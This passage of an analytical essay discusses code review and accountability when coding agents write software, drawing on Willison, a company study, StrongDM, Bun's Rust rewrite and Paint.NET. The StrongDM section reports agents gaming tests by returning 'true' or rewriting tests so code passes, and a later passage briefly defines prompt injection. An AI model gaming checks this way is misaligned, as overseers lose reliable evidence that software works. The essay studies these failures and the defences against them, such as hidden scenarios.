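Accountability could mean a duty to colleagues, a risk to one's professional reputation, or legal liability for damage. Willison argues for the duty to colleagues. He objects to rudeness and wasted time, and he asks for evidence because it spares the reviewer work. He touches on reputation only indirectly, when he says that almost anyone can prompt a model for a thousand-line patch and that the value now lies in proven code. He doesn't discuss who would have to pay if the software harmed someone, and his "dereliction of duty" is a moral charge. He also feels a responsibility for production software that goes beyond colleagues. In remarks from May 2026 that *PR review when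 everyone has LLMs* (2026) quotes, he said he felt guilty about code he hadn't reviewed and wondered whether using it in production was responsible.

The blogger Andy Masley rejects the maxim. He thinks it means only that nobody can socially punish a computer, and that punishment is just a means to an end. In *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, he argues that people already hold computers to much higher standards than humans, and find it easier to detect and correct their bad behaviour. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks machines are beyond control, but a weaker objection to Willison's rule, because a person still has to notice that a particular change was faulty and do something about it, and the submitter is usually well placed to do both.

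The software engineer Paul Bakker agrees that whoever opens a pull request is responsible for it, however much of it an agent wrote. But Bakker (2026), in *How (not) to use AI for pull requests and code reviews*, asks submitters to understand the effects and risks of a change, but not necessarily every line. He also thinks a team should trust its members to have done their checks rather than use review to find out whether they did. That trust may well be enough among colleagues who know each other's work, but an open-source maintainer reviewing a stranger's pull request has little to go on besides the evidence that the code works.

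### Two people on each fault

Willison and Alex Garcia divided the work of showing that the code was sound in their September 2026 audit of Datasette. It was their first thorough audit with coding agents, and they began it after Sevban Dönmez sent in several security reports prepared with the help of AI. Willison (2026), in *Datasette 1.0a39 and 0.65.4 security releases*, says they used Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and went through several rounds looking for problems like those they had already found. Most of the faults affected sites on the public internet that gave logged-in users access to private data.

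A person who misunderstands a fault can easily build the same misunderstanding into both the test and the fix, so the test passes anyway. Involving a second person adds a chance that someone will notice the mistake. Willison (2026) found this arrangement "extremely productive", though he doesn't report how many mistakes it caught.

He and Garcia also withheld some of the tests from the public, because a test that proves a security hole is closed also shows an attacker how to exploit it on any site that hasn't upgraded. For a while, outsiders had to accept part of the proof without being able to check it.

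### Reviewers at a company that doubled its output

Few teams can put two people on every change, especially once agents have multiplied the number of changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their merged pull requests with AI. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers compared the change in each developer's monthly output after starting to use it with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

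Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By the more cautious estimate, AI accounts for roughly a 1.5-fold increase, and wider trends at the company account for the rest of the doubling. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers were not simply cutting their work into smaller pieces. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier one fell slightly.

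The results for reviewers are less comfortable. The total number of pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The company coped mainly by automating review:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
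| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved about twice as many without comment. Changes the company labelled as AI-authored also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging, even after the researchers adjusted for their size.

The steady revert rate suggests that quality did not suddenly collapse, but it shows little else. A faulty change is counted only if somebody notices the fault and undoes the whole change, and He and colleagues acknowledge that the measure misses defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. The company gave its developers unlimited AI tools and had many new projects, so other firms may gain less.

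The load that doubled was the number of pull requests per reviewer, and the study did not measure the hours or effort that reviewing took. It also didn't record whether submitters had tested their changes or attached any evidence, so it can't show whether Willison's procedure would have made review easier. The silent approvals are hard to interpret for the same reason. A reviewer might approve without comment because the author had already proved that the change worked, or because many more pull requests were waiting.

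## When code can go into use without a person reading every line

He et al. studied a company where people reviewed a smaller share of the code as output grew. Willison has also come to review a smaller share of his own code. In March 2025, his golden rule was to commit only code he could explain to someone else, which in practice meant reading it.

### How the standard changed

Willison's view first showed signs of changing in October 2025, the month he proposed "vibe engineering". On 11 October, he wrote that he was beginning to suspect that a key skill in working with coding agents is an intuition for when you don't need to review every line closely (Willison, 2025). He added, "This feels deeply uncomfortable!"

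Then the agents got better. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025. A year later, in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, Willison (2026) called it the first model he had used with Claude Code that generally did the right thing by default. Before that, he had to correct the agent so often that it didn't clearly save him time. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 models had a similar effect on Codex in November 2025. In February 2026 he had named GPT-5.2 instead, so the timing of OpenAI's improvement is slightly uncertain. He spent December experimenting and was using the new agents for real work by January. These are one programmer's impressions, though he reported hearing the same from many others.

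In podcast remarks he published on 6 May 2026, Willison admitted that he was no longer reviewing every line his agents wrote, "even for my production level stuff". His example was a JSON API endpoint, a web address where other programs can fetch the results of a database query. He was sure that Claude Code would get this right, add tests and document it, so he didn't read the code. By his March 2025 definition that makes the endpoint vibe coded, and in the same conversation he called vibe coding software for other people "grossly irresponsible". He found this overlap between vibe coding and his production work upsetting and said he felt guilty about it.

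Willison (2026) expresses no such guilt in his note of 22 August, where he says the key skill is to instruct agents confidently and then verify confidently that they made the change correctly. Sometimes that involves reviewing every line, but he thinks "eyeballing" every line has never been the most effective way to validate a change. This claim covers all software, including code people write by hand, and he gives no evidence for it in the note.

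Willison's March standard was to review the code, test it thoroughly and be able to explain how it works. He now relies mostly on testing and reviews code when the risk calls for it, as he did for sqlite-utils 4.0 and for Datasette's security fixes. The requirement to explain the code has also weakened, though he hasn't announced a change. Someone who hasn't read an endpoint's code can explain what it accepts and returns, but not how it works.

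Willison's guide still tells developers to review code themselves before submitting it to other people. This is consistent with his May admission if the unread code goes only into projects he maintains, where he is the one who risks having to repair it.

### The agent as another team

Willison justifies leaving code unread by saying he has started to treat agents the way he treated other teams when he was an engineering manager at larger organisations. If another team gave his team a service for resizing images, he would read the documentation, resize some images and get on with his own features. He would read the code only if the service turned out to be slow or buggy.

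Willison sees a flaw in his comparison of Claude Code to a software team. A team that ships bad software damages its professional reputation, so it has a reason to be careful. Claude Code has no reputation to lose and can't take accountability for its work. It has only a record of doing straightforward things correctly, in the style he likes.

A coding agent's track record is some reason to trust its work. In *PR review when everyone has LLMs*, the programmer Thomas Karpiniec compares agents to Waymo's driverless cars. At some point the computer will make fewer mistakes than a person doing the same task, and he feels that programming is reaching that point. But Willison's record of agents' work comes from routine jobs, so he can't infer much from it about an unusual one. It also covers particular models, which their makers replace every few months. And if he doesn't read the code, the record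 includes only the failures that somebody runs into.

Another difference, which Willison doesn't raise, may matter more. Somebody on the other team understands the image resizer and can fix it when it breaks, but if an agent writes a feature and nobody reads the code, no person understands it. The comparison is therefore much weaker once something goes wrong. A new agent session can study the code and explain it, which helps a lot, but it may have to guess why the first session made its choices.

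### Trust that grows by getting away with it

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" for what happens when an organisation ignores a safety rule, gets away with it and comes to treat the shortcut as normal. The best-known example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. In his May post, Willison applies the idea to himself, saying that each time a model writes the right code without close monitoring, he risks trusting it "at the wrong moment in the future".

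Willison had already applied the idea to security. In December 2025 he recommended an essay in which Johann Rehberger used it to discuss prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a model will read. The following month Willison predicted a "Challenger disaster" for coding agent security within a year.

The predicted disaster hadn't happened by mid-November 2026, with a few weeks of the forecast left to run. Willison's topic index for a podcast he recorded on the 16th includes "The Challenger disaster that didn't happen: prompt injection". It lists OpenAI's accidental hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as a separate topic. The forecast was about the security of coding agents, so it didn't directly test whether unread code is safe. A year without a disaster is also weak reassurance, because repeated good luck is how people come to accept risky practices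 as normal.

Willison judges such code by how much it has been used rather than by reading a random sample of the agent's routine work, though a sample could turn up faults that nobody has run into yet. A hundred commits, a good introductory page and comprehensive tests used to show that a programmer had taken care over a project. He can now produce all of that in half an hour, and he can't tell by looking whether the result is good, even when the project is his own. He would much rather have a vibe-coded tool that its author has used every day for two weeks than one its author has barely run. For a big company buying customer management software, he suggests waiting until at least two other giant enterprises have used it successfully for six months.

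Two weeks of daily use should expose most of the faults that get in the author's way, but it is a poor test for faults that nobody notices. The sqlite-utils bug that silently undid deletions was probably in the library long before Fable found it, and a security hole may do no visible harm until an attacker looks for it. Someone also has to use the code before it has passed this test.

### What three projects used instead of reading

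In January, Willison (2026) summarised a scale by Dan Shapiro, modelled on the levels of driving automation. At level 0 a model completes snippets of code. At level 1 it works like an intern and at level 2 like a junior developer, and a person reviews everything. At level 3 the person reviews code full time, most of it written by AI. At level 4 they act more like a manager, working on specifications and plans while the agents do the rest. Level 5 is the "dark factory", which turns specifications into software and is named after robot factories that need no lights. People stop reading every line somewhere between levels 3 and 4, which is roughly where Willison's May post places him for routine features.

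StrongDM, which makes security software, set up a three-person team in July 2025 that ended up at level 5. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, co-founder McCarthy (2026) gives the team's rules, which forbid people to write or review code. The agents soon took shortcuts. An agent can pass a narrow test with code that just returns "true", or rewrite a test stored alongside the code so that the code passes.

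The team responded with scenarios, each describing something a user wants to do from start to finish. The team often kept these scenarios outside the codebase, away from the agents writing the software. A model judged the results, and the team estimated what fraction of the runs would satisfy the user. Because the product managed people's access to other services, the team also had agents build working imitations of six of those services, including Slack, Jira and Google Docs. Simulated users could run thousands of scenarios an hour on the imitations, including failures that would be dangerous to try on the real services.

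An agent that misunderstands Slack's documentation could put the same mistake into both the imitation and the product. Willison (2026) reports in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* that the imitations had to work with the popular client libraries programmers already use to connect to the real services. This was a good defence against shared mistakes because the team's own agents hadn't written those libraries.

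McCarthy's benchmark is to spend at least $1,000 a day on models for each engineer. Willison visited the team in October 2025 and found its work very convincing, but he puts that cost at $20,000 a month and says it makes the approach far less interesting to him. McCarthy gives no count of the faults that reached customers, so outsiders have to judge the method by its design. He also has a commercial interest in the idea, because he has since founded Diffusion, which builds software factories for "high-consequence settings", according to his speaker biography on Sched.

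Bun, a widely used set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, provides better evidence. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Sumner (2026), describes how he moved it from the programming language Zig to Rust. He was tired of crashes and memory leaks, and Rust's compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause them. In 11 days, using up to about 64 copies of Claude at once, he produced a change that added 1,009,272 lines. The model use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices, but Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun.

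The main substitute for reading was a test suite that existed before the rewrite. It makes more than a million checks, and because it is written in TypeScript, it could test the Rust version without changes to the tests. Two more copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw only the change, not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume it was wrong. One reviewer caught code that compiled and looked plausible but would have freed a block of memory while another library was still using it. Sumner also read a lot of the code himself, comparing the Zig and the Rust side by side.

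By 8 July, eight weeks after the merge, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the rewrite had introduced, all since fixed. Two of them help test Willison's August claim about reading. In one, the original code did necessary work inside a debugging check. Rust leaves such checks out of the version that users get, so the work stopped happening. The old and new lines look nearly the same, and a careful reader could easily miss the difference. In the other, an agent had set a size limit to a placeholder value, marked as such in a comment. Nobody replaced it, and real projects ran into the limit. More than a million automated checks missed the mistake, but anyone who read that line would probably have caught it.

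Claude Code has used the Rust version of Bun since 17 June. Willison inspected Claude Code in July and concluded that the new version was running on millions of devices. Sumner lists 128 old bugs that it fixes and says that barely anyone noticed the switch. More regressions may have surfaced later, since Bun itself had so far offered the rewrite only as a test release. The method relies on comparing a translation with the old program, so few teams could use it for a new feature, which has no earlier version.

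Rick Brewster relied more on limiting who would be exposed. His 180,000 unreviewed lines in Paint.NET replace Microsoft's Direct2D graphics library so that the editor can run on Linux through Wine, which runs Windows software on other systems. Willison (2026) quotes Brewster as saying he could not possibly review that much code. The rest of the editor is about 700,000 lines and took him more than 20 years. He did supervise Claude and caught it mismanaging resources and making some really bad design decisions.

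The Paint.NET blog post *Paint.NET 5.2 Beta (build 9771)* describes the Wine support as "very much experimental" and warns of crashes and missing features. Brewster has also moved it into a separate download, so Windows users don't have to depend on it. He is applying the March 2025 tests for vibe coding to a much larger program, and the arrangement seems reasonable as long as the warning stays accurate.

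### Objections to leaving code unread

Bun's tests are good evidence because they existed before the agents started. When an agent writes both the code and the tests, the tests can repeat the code's mistakes. In February Willison called this "the most consequential question in software development right now". He has several partial answers: the agent can show that a test fails without the change, a person can try the feature, and a team can hide its test scenarios from the agent, as StrongDM did. Yet in May he still cited the tests that Claude would add as a reason to trust an endpoint he hadn't read, even though his February reasoning implies that such tests are weak evidence.

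It is also less clear who is responsible for code that no person has read. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* argues that StrongDM's approach inverts how people assign responsibility for what software does, and that existing regulation isn't ready for it. Willison's maxim about accountability doesn't settle who is legally responsible.

Armin Ronacher, who created the Python web framework Flask, worries that coding agents can erode a team's shared understanding of its system. In a passage that Willison (2026) quoted in July, he points out that a programmer who wanted to change a colleague's storage code used to have to read it and ask questions. Much of the time this took was wasted, but some of it helped the two find out whether they still agreed about the system. An agent lets them skip that conversation. Ronacher compares the result to a Tower of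 Babel that keeps rising after shared understanding has collapsed, because nothing fails straight away. In his slides for AI Engineer (2026), a conference in London, he adds that agents can build up in days the technical debt that used to take months.

Patel and colleagues found that agents usually had more trouble extending unreviewed agent code than human code, which lends this some support. The models they tested came out before Claude Fable 5, so the gap may be smaller now.

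Willison has no full reply to Ronacher. In June he quoted a similar warning from the engineer Charity Majors, who wrote that "institutional knowledge evaporates" when teams ship code faster than engineers can read it. He called the design of feedback loops between AI enthusiasts and sceptics a fascinating problem but didn't propose any. He may feel the loss of knowledge less than most, since he often works alone on projects he designed. His pace is still a reason for concern. In three weeks of November 2026 he released three versions of Datasette and five of LLM, his tool for working with language models.

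Karpiniec trusts OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more than himself for much of his work, but he still thinks responsible developers need some connection to the code. He wants developers to read the key parts of their own changes and skim the rest, looking for edits to unrelated modules or hundreds of lines handling an unimportant case. He thinks reviewers should ask whether the change suits the product instead of spending their time reading the code, and they can have a model answer questions about it. He makes an exception for medical devices and aircraft.

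Willison's August note is compatible with all of this but has no rule for when to read the code, though his practice suggests one. He left a routine endpoint unread because he expected it to be right and could check its output. He reviewed Datasette's security fixes, where a mistake could expose private data without anyone noticing. It is hard to tell in advance which kind of code you have, since an endpoint that returns the right data to the wrong person can look fine in a test.
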